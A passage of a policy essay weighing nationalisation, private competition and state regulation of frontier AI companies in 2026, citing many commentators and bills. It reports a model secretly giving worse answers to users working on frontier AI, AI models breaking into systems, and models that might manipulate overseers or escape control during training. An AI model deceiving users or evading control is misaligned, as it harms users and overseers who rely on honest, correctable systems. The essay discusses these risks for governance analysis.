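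Competition between companies would not solve this problem. Smith says that if one company controlled superintelligence, its chief executive would be "the Emperor of Earth". If several did, they would be warlords, and elected governments would be subordinate to all of them. Smith is replying partly to Dean Ball, who called the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic an attack on private property. Smith also dislikes the administration's conduct but argues that property rights can't settle the matter because they depend on a state strong enough to enforce them.

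One objection is that a monopoly on force has never required the state to make its own weapons. Private companies build American tanks and submarines. But AI might be more like nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner notes that companies help to develop the components of a nuclear weapon, but the government never lets them possess a finished one. An AI developer has the finished product on its own computers as soon as training ends. If the state wants to keep companies from possessing superintelligence, it has to control the place where they train it, which is close to running the project. Smith does not draw this conclusion. He is just as concerned about the public, who can already use powerful AI agents without a licence, and requiring one would leave the developers in private hands.

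Some people in the industry are sympathetic to a public project. Sam Altman, who still runs a private AI company, said in March that he had long suspected AGI would be better built as "a government project", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

### The argument for public ownership

The case for public ownership can be made without assuming superintelligence or a foreign rival. In the New York Times article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders argues that companies trained their models on the books, songs, computer code and conversations of millions of people, mostly without permission or payment. He adds that AI will change those people's work and lives, but a handful of billionaires decide how to develop it. If the public supplied the training data and bears the consequences, he argues, it should receive the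 wealth and have a say in the decisions.

On 18 June 2026, Senator Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a stake in the largest AI companies. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, these companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% in their own shares. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them so that the public received half of the AI business. A seven-member commission would manage the shares and use their voting rights to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

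The office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying 5% a year, or more than $1,000 to every American. These figures are consistent, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion and the country has about 340 million people. At their November valuations, half of Anthropic and half of OpenAI are together worth less than $1.4 trillion, so most of the fund would have to come from other companies. Anthropic is still making an operating loss. Unless the companies began to pay large dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to make its payments, and the public would lose votes with every sale.

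The bill's two aims also conflict. Senator Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and has separately asked the companies to pause. One Thousand Means, which supports nationalisation, objects that a country that funded social programmes from AI shares would come to depend on AI growth and find it harder to stop. Schneier, in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, suspects that AI executives are open to public stakes because they expect favourable policies worth more than the shares they give up. He would rather tax the industry's energy use and have the government build its own AI.

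The commission may be less independent than it sounds. One Thousand Means points out that the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, gave the president the power to dismiss the leaders of independent agencies. If the ruling covers the new commission, a president could replace commissioners because of how they voted, though only with others from Congress's list whom the Senate approved.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders would wait for OpenAI and Anthropic to fail, then have the government take them over. They doubt that the two can survive as private firms, because profits from each new model are so short-lived. After the takeover, the government would separate the researchers from the data centres. The researchers would work on civil-service pay in national laboratories supervised by Congress. The data centres would be run much like water or electricity utilities,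 with local or regional owners and regulated prices. Schneier and Sanders note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, though none spends nearly as much as the American companies.

The proposal, which appeared in August, is a plan for what to do after a crash. Three months later, Anthropic held a record share sale. The sale doesn't prove the plan wrong, but there has been no crash so far, and there is no failed company to rescue.

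In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, an October 2026 column for the news site Zeteo, the national-security journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for nationalizing the companies now. He observes that people inside them predict human extinction and keep working, while others suspect that such predictions are meant to inflate share prices. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies are building something that could kill everyone or committing fraud. Ackerman sees either possibility as a reason to take the companies away from their owners, so his argument doesn't depend on believing the forecasts.

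Some readers took the column as a call for a bailout. Ackerman replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, that the Defense Production Act could be "the lever of victory", and that this was a question of sovereignty. His view on sovereignty is close to Thompson's and Smith's. But Ackerman wants to make the American left more ambitious about taking industries from their owners, and he regards AI's growing place in the security state as part of the problem. Confiscation without payment would also conflict with the constitutional rule on compensation.

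An older proposal, Charles Jennings's 2023 Politico article *There's Only One Way To Control AI*, falls between the two camps. Jennings is a former chief executive of an AI company that trained a system to match photographs of the same person. The system unexpectedly identified a colleague and his young son as relatives, though Jennings could see no resemblance. Even with full access to the code and data, he never learned how it did this. He concluded that transparency rules would achieve little and that Congress could not write safeguards fast enough.

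Jennings therefore wanted the federal government to take control of the most advanced models through a "Humane AI Commission", run by experts and kept as far from party politics as possible. He said leaving AI to large technology companies was like President Truman entrusting nuclear bombs to Westinghouse. He wanted the president elected in 2024 to announce the plan within 100 days of taking office, but Trump did not.

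The left is divided over nationalisation. Dustin Guastella, in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that any public bailout should bring public ownership. A reply in the same magazine, *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), calls AI a weapon against workers, designed to cheapen their labour, and argues that a change of owner would not alter this. Voters seem less divided. The newsletter One Thousand Means cites a Verasight poll in which 69% of Americans supported taking half the stock of AI companies for the public. It calls this support for nationalisation, but the question was about shares, and people who want a dividend may not want the government to run a laboratory.

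### Two kinds of public project

The two arguments for state action apply in nearly opposite circumstances. In Aschenbrenner's, the government steps in because AI has succeeded so well that no company can be trusted with it, whereas in Schneier and Sanders's, it steps in because AI has failed as a business.

The resulting institutions would also have different purposes. Aschenbrenner's project is meant to reach superintelligence before China does, so it would hide its methods and watch its staff. Schneier and Sanders want open, transparent models and would drop the pursuit of AGI in favour of making AI useful. Publishing a laboratory's models would give China what Aschenbrenner wants to guard, while keeping them secret would give citizens little chance to exercise the democratic control that Schneier and Sanders want.

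Owning AI companies is also different from directing them. Aschenbrenner's proposal could leave every share in private hands, provided that the government directed a single effort. Senator Sanders's bill would transfer half the shares but leave several companies competing, with public representatives able to obstruct their plans, so it is an ownership reform rather than a state-run project. It would do little about the race to the bottom unless the commission used its votes to slow all the companies at once. The commission could in principle do this because it would hold half of each company, and this power may be the bill's most overlooked feature.

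One Thousand Means tries to combine the two arguments. It blames competition for the summer's break-ins by AI models. It wants government officials placed inside the companies with the power to stop dangerous work, followed if necessary by a single public laboratory, and argues that state control would help the United States negotiate a slowdown with China. The newsletter answers the objection that this would put Trump in charge of AI by saying that the executive branch already has that power in practice, and that the choice is whether to build democratic institutions around it. The Fable 5 episode gives this reply some support, but an administration that owned the only laboratory would have much more power than one that can block a model for two weeks.

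### Safety features for a single project

How dangerous such a laboratory would be depends partly on its design, which most of its supporters barely discuss. Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance about a single AGI project under direct government control. She takes no position on whether the United States should have one, and proposes seven features that would reduce its risks:

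1. Information escalation. Technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list of dangerous ones. Staff can raise objections anonymously through a representative.
2. Pause protocols. Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run at once, but longer pauses need approval from increasingly senior people. The president can also order a halt.
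3. Board oversight. Congress gives a civilian board of technical experts the legal power to forbid the training or internal use of a model.
4. Audit and risk monitoring. One team checks whether the safety rules work and whether staff follow them. A separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
5. A geopolitics division. It tracks rivals' progress and prepares for events such as the theft of model weights, a military threat or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
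6. A verification project. A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are obeying a future treaty on AI, perhaps through controls built into chips.
7. An automated research plan. The board limits what AI systems may do when they carry out AI research themselves, and supervision increases as they speed it up.

Many of the details come from other dangerous industries. Any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it by pulling a cord. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American intelligence system that in its first year cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. AI also needs some new precautions, such as ensuring that the colleague who carries out an order to pause has no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people.

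The board's main tool would be the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the next step is safe. Staff would have to present one before training a model, after the main phase of training, before using the model internally, and before giving it more access to systems or data. Each time, the project could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed. The burden of proof would therefore fall on those who wanted to go ahead. American nuclear regulators similarly require a reactor's designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

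A single project has the advantage that it could set one danger threshold for stopping and keep to it without fear of a domestic competitor. Competing companies can each promise to stop at a certain level of danger, but any of them may weaken the promise if a less careful rival pulls ahead. The project's leaders would still fear foreign competitors, which Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges could tempt them to accept more risk. The board would be the main protection against that, but if *Trump v. Slaughter* applies, the president could dismiss its members.

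Hastings-Woodhouse also concludes that nobody can yet make a full safety case for systems much more advanced than those of 2025. A project that followed her rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time, while researchers worked out how to make such a case. Congress would have to decide beforehand whether to fund that project or the Commission's race to AGI, because the same laboratory could not do both.

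## The case for competing private companies

Leopold Aschenbrenner calls it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a startup develop superintelligence. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, agrees that it is crazy to entrust private companies with such a technology. But in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Patel (2026) writes that "nobody is qualified to steward the development of superintelligence," and he sees no reason to think the Pentagon or the White House would do better than the companies.

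On this view, competition between private companies matters because the people in charge of frontier AI may turn out to be neither wise nor careful. If one of several companies behaves badly, its customers and staff can go to another. A state-run project would have no domestic rival, and the government running it already commands the army and the police.

### Obedient machines and vague laws

Patel expects AI systems to do nearly all the work of soldiers, police officers and officials within 20 years. Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and sometimes those people have refused, as East German border guards did when crowds reached the Berlin Wall in 1989. A workforce of AI systems that always obeyed would remove this restraint.

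Patel uses surveillance to show how soon this could matter. The United States has about 100 million CCTV cameras. Having an AI model examine one frame from each camera every ten seconds would cost about $30 billion a year, at 1,000 tokens (the units in which models process data) per frame and ten cents per million tokens. Patel assumes that prices fall tenfold each year, so the same surveillance would cost $300 million two years later. Roodman's estimate implies a slightly faster decline.

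Patel fears that safety regulation would give a government like this more power. An administration could decide that a model that criticises its tariffs is manipulative, or that one that refuses to spy on citizens poses an "autonomy risk". He points out that the National Security Agency once collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a law about records "relevant" to an investigation, and that the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with two statutes written for other purposes. Patel would rather ban specific destructive uses of AI, as governments did with the weapons that industrialisation made possible, and pass laws limiting what the government itself may do with it.

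This is a good argument against giving officials vague powers, but a weaker one against giving them any. Officials improvised in 2026 partly because no suitable law existed. A law that let them delay a model only if it failed a published test might leave less room for abuse than export controls did.

Patel also concedes that competition offers little protection against surveillance. If the three leading companies all refused to help, some other supplier would have an equally good model within about a year. The Pentagon did not have to wait that long in February, when it turned to OpenAI. Competition stops any one company from dictating terms to the government, but it also makes a company that objects easy to replace. Patel therefore looks to laws and political norms to prevent mass surveillance.

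### Property and power outside the state

Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, left government in 2025 and became a critic of the administration. In *Clawed*, he accepts that private firms probably should not use contracts to set policy for the military. But the Department of War could have cancelled Anthropic's contract and told its other suppliers not to accept such terms. Instead, Hegseth threatened to stop every military contractor from doing business with the company, which Ball calls attempted "corporate murder". Ball sees no difference in principle between this and the government demanding that Google sell it everyone's search history, then punishing the company if it refused. The government might pay companies for what it took, but they could not refuse to sell.

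Noah Smith's reply, that property rights depend on a state strong enough to enforce them, does not answer a practical point that Ball made on the EconTalk podcast (Hoover Institution, 2026). Ball said that when foreign governments told him America was an unreliable partner, he used to answer that they were dealing with Microsoft, which is more stable than any administration and has a better credit rating than the US government. Chinese technology companies find it harder to sell abroad because buyers assume they serve the Chinese military. A state-run project would give American AI the same disadvantage.

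Ball also argues that a society works out how to handle a new technology through millions of people dealing with it at once. A small group of busy officials deciding in secret would miss most of what those people learn. This is partly why he dislikes the June executive order, which lets intelligence agencies test models the public has never heard of against standards nobody may disclose. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he says a government monopoly on frontier AI could have "very scary outcomes" for civil liberties, whoever is president. He wants AI spread so widely that every bank, university and industry has a reason to resist a government seizure.

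Companies may have some power to restrain the state even now. Ball cites reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, kept its Anthropic contract and honoured the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If so, one part of the military accepted terms that the rest had treated as intolerable. But the company has this power because the agency needs a particular product, and voters have no say in how the company uses that power.

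In June 2026 Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a frontier AI policy team. He says he can still write independently, but he now works for a company that a state-run project would probably absorb. He made his arguments about property and foreign trust three months before the announcement.

### Whether a government could do the work

The economist Tyler Cowen makes a more practical objection in a March 2026 column for The Free Press, summarised in TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026). He argues that the Manhattan Project succeeded under central control, but private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state plays a much larger part in the economy. Leading researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, which governments do not pay, and governments have a poor record of building advanced software at scale. Cowen concludes that nationalisation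 would give America's competitors the lead.

*The government has no business in AI*, an article from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives two examples of the government's trouble with technology projects. Healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website, failed at launch despite years of preparation, and the tax service needed billions of dollars to replace systems written in a nearly extinct programming language. According to openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger, who called for serious regulation of AI, also told Canadian members of parliament that governments could not easily match the companies' talent. He attributed the high salaries at AI companies to investors' belief that the companies will build superintelligence and make trillions from it.

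Recruiting researchers would be harder for some public projects than for others. It would be a serious problem under Schneier and Sanders's proposal, which would put researchers on civil-service pay, although they expect the government to hire after a crash, when private salaries would presumably be lower. It would be less of a problem for Aschenbrenner's joint venture, which could leave researchers on the companies' payrolls. Governments can also build technical skill in narrow fields. Ball, who opposes putting the National Security Agency in charge of testing AI models, calls its computer-security experts "quite excellent".

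Cowen (2026) also writes in *The AI arms race* that the biggest risk comes from the government with the most powerful AI, which could become "the bad guy itself". He cites the Vietnam War as a reminder that America is not always a force for good. He therefore wants fast private development and careful military purchasing, combined with the anti-war scepticism of the 1960s, and admits that these are not entirely consistent. If the companies advance quickly and the military buys what they make, the government he fears becomes stronger too.

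Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, argues that American software and internet companies came to lead the world because entrepreneurs could try things without asking permission. In broadcasting and telephony, he says, the government controlled licences, prices and entry to the market, and protected monopolies stagnated. His explanation, taken from the economist Alfred Kahn, is that a regulator responsible for keeping a service running comes to depend on the companies that provide it and starts to treat their interests as the public's. In the late 1970s, Kahn took over the board that set American air fares and routes, and concluded that abolishing it was the only effective way to help passengers.

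Thierer expects political interference even if the government owns only a small stake in an AI company. The Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. With a similar share in an AI company, officials could press it to change its models' answers about them. Thierer thinks the danger is greater with AI than with steel because officials could censor the models' output.

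The history is less one-sided than Thierer suggests, since the Pentagon paid for the network from which the internet grew. Frontier AI is also enormously expensive to build, whereas a few students could start an early internet company with almost no money. Thierer's argument is therefore stronger for the many businesses that build products on AI models than for the few that train them.

### Open global investment

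These arguments do not answer Senator Sanders's complaint that private development gives the wealth and power to a few people. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to spread both more widely without nationalisation. He proposes that one or more companies build AGI, that people and governments worldwide buy shares in them, and that the host country regulate them but give up much of its power to seize them.

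Bostrom illustrates this with an American company that has three classes of share. All three carry the same claim on profits, but class A shares have one vote each, class B ten and class C a thousand. Anyone in the world could buy class A. The company might sell the other two only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI, and give some class C shares to its founders. Foreign governments, including America's rivals, could also invest, perhaps up to 20% per country.

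These investors would need to believe that the United States would not take the company once it became valuable. Bostrom thinks AI companies would be more tempting targets than arms manufacturers, because they could make enormous profits while employing few people. He suggests several protections:

- The US government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares, ideally in laws and treaties.
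- The company would keep some data centres and intellectual property abroad, so that no single government could seize everything.
- Several countries would hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending approval.
- Wealthy and powerful people in many countries would own shares, and would lose money if a government confiscated them.

The government could still forbid the sale of an unsafe product, vet technical staff, or halt development of more advanced models until the company met safety standards. Bostrom suggests that officials might also have to work inside the company or sit on an oversight board, because AI might advance faster than anyone can write rules.

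These retained powers make the promises to investors less valuable. A government that can stop a company's research can destroy most of the company's value without taking any shares. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Fable 5 without seizing any property. Bostrom acknowledges that the United States might restrict sales abroad and that China would therefore probably continue its own projects. He claims only that rivals would be somewhat less desperate if they shared in the profits than if they faced a national project.

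When Bostrom wrote the paper, Anthropic and OpenAI were both closed to ordinary investors. Anthropic's listing has since brought it closer to his model, but only in ownership, because the founders' special share still lets them outvote the other investors on most matters.

Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several. If there were only one, governments might subsidise it, hinder its rivals and let it buy them. Patel says that if only one organisation could build AI powerful enough to take over the world, that organisation should not be a private company.

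### The inequality comparison

Bostrom argues that his model would also be fairer than a US national project, and supports this with Gini coefficients, which measure how unequally a population shares something. A coefficient of 0 means everyone has the same amount, and 1 means one person has everything.

Measured by the Gini coefficient, ownership of a US national project would be slightly more unequal than ownership under Bostrom's own model. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned the project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the Lorenz curve would stay at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rise in a straight line to the full amount. The area under the curve would be 0.021, and the coefficient is one minus twice that area, or about 0.96. For his own model, Bostrom uses the ownership of shares worldwide. No standard database gives that coefficient, but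 the one for all wealth is about 0.89 and shares are more concentrated than other wealth, so he estimates 0.90 to 0.92.

The result assumes that foreigners get nothing from the national project. If the United States gave 6% of the proceeds to the rest of the world in equal shares, the project's coefficient would fall to 0.90, at the bottom of Bostrom's range. Aschenbrenner's plan already includes sharing peaceful benefits with other countries. Bostrom could reply that the gains from his model would spread too, because governments in many countries would tax dividends and, if several companies competed, customers would keep much of the benefit through lower prices.

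Bostrom's open investment model would include more people than the national project, but ownership would be much more concentrated at the top. The largest 1% of owners worldwide would hold about half or more of the total, since the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth and share ownership is even more concentrated than wealth. In the national project, the largest 1% of owners would hold about 24%, because each American has the same stake.

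Neither coefficient measures control. If founders held 1% of a company's shares, all in class C, and everyone else held class A, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Control of a national project could be just as concentrated. Bostrom notes that Harry Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project while he was vice-president. Equal ownership on paper would give Americans little power over a secret laboratory that answered to the president. The comparison of coefficients is better evidence that a national project would exclude most of humanity than that open investment would give them a say.

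### A race to the top

Competition might also make AI safer. Anthropic's leaders use the phrase "race to the top" for the idea that when one company adopts a good safety practice, customers, staff and the public press its rivals to match it.

Rivals have the skill and the motive to find faults in each other's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5, and Anthropic could then try the same technique on competing models. A single national laboratory would have no other domestic models to compare with its own, and secrecy could stop outsiders from testing its models.

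Companies can also copy safety methods that a rival publishes, and a company that withholds its test results may look careless beside one that releases them. Businesses that rely on AI will often pay more for a system that does what they ask and does not leak their data. Customer pressure can work quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a policy of secretly giving worse answers to users working on frontier model development. In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball describes near-universal anger among users of the social network X, and the company soon reversed the policy.

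The same users also complained that Fable's openly declared safeguards were far too strict. Customers reward the kinds of safety they want for themselves. They have less reason to pay for a safeguard that stops a stranger from building a biological weapon, particularly if it sometimes blocks their own harmless requests. Schneier and Sanders think competing models are nearly interchangeable. If so, a company can charge little extra for being more careful.

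Market pressure is weakest before a model's public release, because customers cannot reject it and rivals cannot test it. Ball expects companies to make their most consequential decisions during this period, when they use new AI systems to develop even better ones.

### The shared safety problem

Patel accepts that safety creates the collective-action problem that drives a race to the bottom. A company that slows down its use of AI to improve AI falls behind, and the public is still in danger if a rival carries on. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, that are limited only by money and physical resources.

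Good intentions may not be enough to resist this pressure. Schneier and Sanders point out that the founders of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic, started their companies because they did not trust existing developers with AI. They argue that market incentives then captured both companies. If so, starting another safety-minded company would add one more competitor to the race.

The companies could agree to slow down together, but competition law may treat an agreement between rivals to hold back products as a cartel. The think tank CNAS (2026) wants the government to say when AI companies may coordinate on safety. Ball is interested in having the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, publish a letter promising not to act against a narrow agreement of this kind. He warns that companies could use safety as an excuse to hold back competitors, and gives Fable's secret degradation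 as an example. The letter would also only permit an agreement, without requiring any company to sign it or keep to it.

Ball goes further in *Leviathan Waking*, which calls for Congress to pass a law that restrains both the companies and the government. Elected politicians would decide questions of value, such as how much catastrophic risk to accept. Competing private oversight bodies, supervised by the state, would work out how to meet those standards, an idea Ball takes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. This system could keep technical judgements away from politicians with grudges, but if developers could choose their own overseer, the overseers might compete by being lenient.

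Bostrom would leave the number of companies open. If safety requires the leading developer to be able to pause, governments could license only one company and still let the whole world invest in it. That would solve the domestic part of the problem by ending competition.

Patel has no such plan. He accepts that regulation could help companies coordinate and that some regulation is inevitable, but says, "I honestly don't know how to design a regulatory architecture" that would not tempt a government to take control of society. He is therefore choosing between two dangers, and fears an abusive government more than an uncoordinated industry. Someone who thinks a rushed company could lose control of superintelligence has good reason to choose differently, because having competitors would not help once one of them had made that mistake.

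Patel says his main disagreement with supporters of state control is about the market. He expects many companies to stay closely matched at every level of the industry, and would change his mind about private ownership if one pulled so far ahead that it could take over the world. He does not say how large a lead would be too large. A government that waited until the lead was unmistakable might find the company already too powerful to control.

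## The case for private ownership under state authority

People who favour private ownership under state authority think it matters less who owns an AI company than who can order it to stop. Companies would keep building frontier AI for profit, but the government could forbid them to train or release a model, or make them withdraw one already released.

In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He wants an arrangement in which the government could halt a company's work, but the company would have its own money, staff and lawyers and could challenge the government in court.

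A regulator that doesn't build AI also has less reason to excuse AI's faults. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974. A state-run AI project would combine promotion and regulation again unless an independent board supervised it.

### Defence contractors, banks and licensed products

American law already gives the state authority over private businesses. A company that does classified work for the Pentagon needs security clearances for itself and the staff involved, and must limit the influence of foreign owners. Government staff often work inside its factories to check progress and quality. Showing controlled technical data to a foreign employee legally counts as an export and may need a licence. The Pentagon also has power as the company's main, and sometimes only, customer.

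Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that under such security, investigators might ask AI researchers about their finances, sexual preferences and drug habits. Researchers might need permission to attend a conference abroad, and might work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones. Belfield expects this to hurt recruitment and slow research. Companies couldn't easily impose all these measures themselves, because US law bars them from discriminating against non-citizens unless the government requires it.

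The government's power as a customer would carry over less well, since Anthropic could easily afford to lose its Pentagon contract.

Bank supervisors examine the whole institution rather than approving each loan. They set rules on how much capital a bank must hold, and at the largest banks some examiners work on site permanently. They can read internal records, demand changes, impose fines and remove executives. If a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation takes it over and usually sells it. Similar supervision of an AI company would cover models it uses internally and never releases. Some AI companies now let outside evaluators work inside them by agreement, but those evaluators have no power to give orders.

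Examiners can also find a problem and fail to make the bank fix it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks.

A company cannot operate a nuclear plant or sell a new drug until it shows that the product is safe enough and a regulator gives permission. *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts this approach to AI, drawing mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. A developer would need authorisation before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The authorisation would record the model's expected abilities and the safety measures the regulator had verified. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to test each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would set the conditions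 for its use and the safety duties that continued after release.

The table shows what each system might require of an AI company.

| Template | Before training | Before release | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractor | Clear staff and buildings; get licences to share controlled work with foreign researchers | Satisfy the government buyer; get export licences for foreign customers | Report the breach; face a suspended contract or a ban on new ones |
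| Supervised bank | Show examiners that security, safety staff and finances match the risks | Fix weaknesses that examiners find, without needing approval for each model | Notify the supervisor quickly; obey orders, which could include replacing executives |
| Licensed plant or drug | Get permission for the training run | Pass agreed tests and get a licence | Report the incident; restrict or withdraw the model until the regulator is satisfied |

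Defence-contractor rules are best suited to preventing theft and foreign misuse. They would do less about a well-guarded model that its developer could not control. A licence required only for release would come too late if the model escaped during training or caused harm inside the company. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes that regulation begin early in development, but it acknowledges that developers might secretly use unapproved models internally, and that regulators still need a complete list of requirements for a safe release and reliable experiments to test them. Bank-style supervision could start before anyone had solved those problems, because examiners can use their judgement.

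### A forecast of growing control

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI governance, expects state control to grow piece by piece. In 2024 it put forward its soft-nationalisation thesis as an alternative to Aschenbrenner's forecast of a single government project. It reasons that private American companies will be among the first to build AI that matters greatly to national security, and that the US government prioritises military and technological superiority, so officials will want more control as AI becomes more powerful.

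Convergence Analysis thinks officials will rarely need to own AI companies to control them. Buying companies worth trillions of dollars would be very expensive and would go against decades of American policy. The AI laboratories inside Google and Microsoft would also be hard to separate from the rest of the business. The government can instead combine lesser measures, which Convergence Analysis sorts into 13 categories, including limits on customers, restrictions on publishing research, staff vetting and government shareholdings. Even in a scenario where China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of American researchers with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars, it expects the government to exert only a low level of control.

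Convergence Analysis presents this as a forecast and says it does not recommend any of the measures. It also expects the government not to slow frontier AI unless rivals such as China agree to do the same. Officials could therefore tightly control a company's staff and customers while urging it to work faster. Someone who wants state authority for the sake of safety still has to argue for a law that provides it.

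The testing arrangements and export controls of 2026 fit the thesis, but so would almost anything else the government did short of a full takeover, because the thesis covers 13 groups of measures.

### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's draft bill

In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought detailed rules might miss the most important risks, and concluded that laws should make companies disclose their safety tests and serious incidents. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding regulation, largely because of Mythos's hacking ability. He compares frontier AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design them badly.

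Amodei wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for government-authorised private organisations. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, subject to safeguards against political favouritism. He says AI may need more aggressive regulation if it later comes to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", but he does not say what kind.

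In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

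Anthropic said the draft represented the proposals it had advocated since June. Under aviation law, an airline cannot put a new type of aircraft into service until the FAA certifies it, but the draft would let a company release a model unless the Commerce Department persuaded a federal court to stop it. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would not have to defer to the department or to the outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

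Hashim also criticises the draft for letting evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would override several state safety laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim does think the draft's provisions on company security, failures of containment and automated AI research improve on the main bill before Congress.

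Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that policymakers had asked to see the company's ideas as a bill and that the draft left out some measures the company wanted. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will rewrite part of the draft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, still objected that even as an opening offer, the draft suggested Anthropic would accept a weak law.

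Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's recent treatment by the government. The company has reason to want protection from arbitrary orders, but a law that made every order difficult to issue would also protect a reckless competitor.

### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the main safety bill in Congress, in the House in July 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), an earlier draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

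The bill places heavier duties on larger developers, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on its abilities and risks when it deploys the model.
- A developer that also has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly independent audit.
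- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also hire an independent verification organisation, which needs a licence from the Commerce Department and can see the developer's unredacted records at any time.

The last requirement resembles bank supervision, except that the examiners work for a private organisation. If they find that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, they have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary can then suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it. The company can ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then challenge it in court. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day.

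The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would not require developers to get a licence to train or release a model. A verifier would judge whether the safety measures are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with enormous expected benefits might therefore pass despite a serious chance of disaster. A fixed limit on risk, like the one for reactor meltdowns, would stay the same however large the expected benefits were.

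The FRONTIER Act has moved slowly. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

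### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes four institutions that would extend state authority beyond one country:

1. Domestic regulation. Companies would notify the government before large training runs and might later need its approval. Regulators could also decide whether to allow a release.
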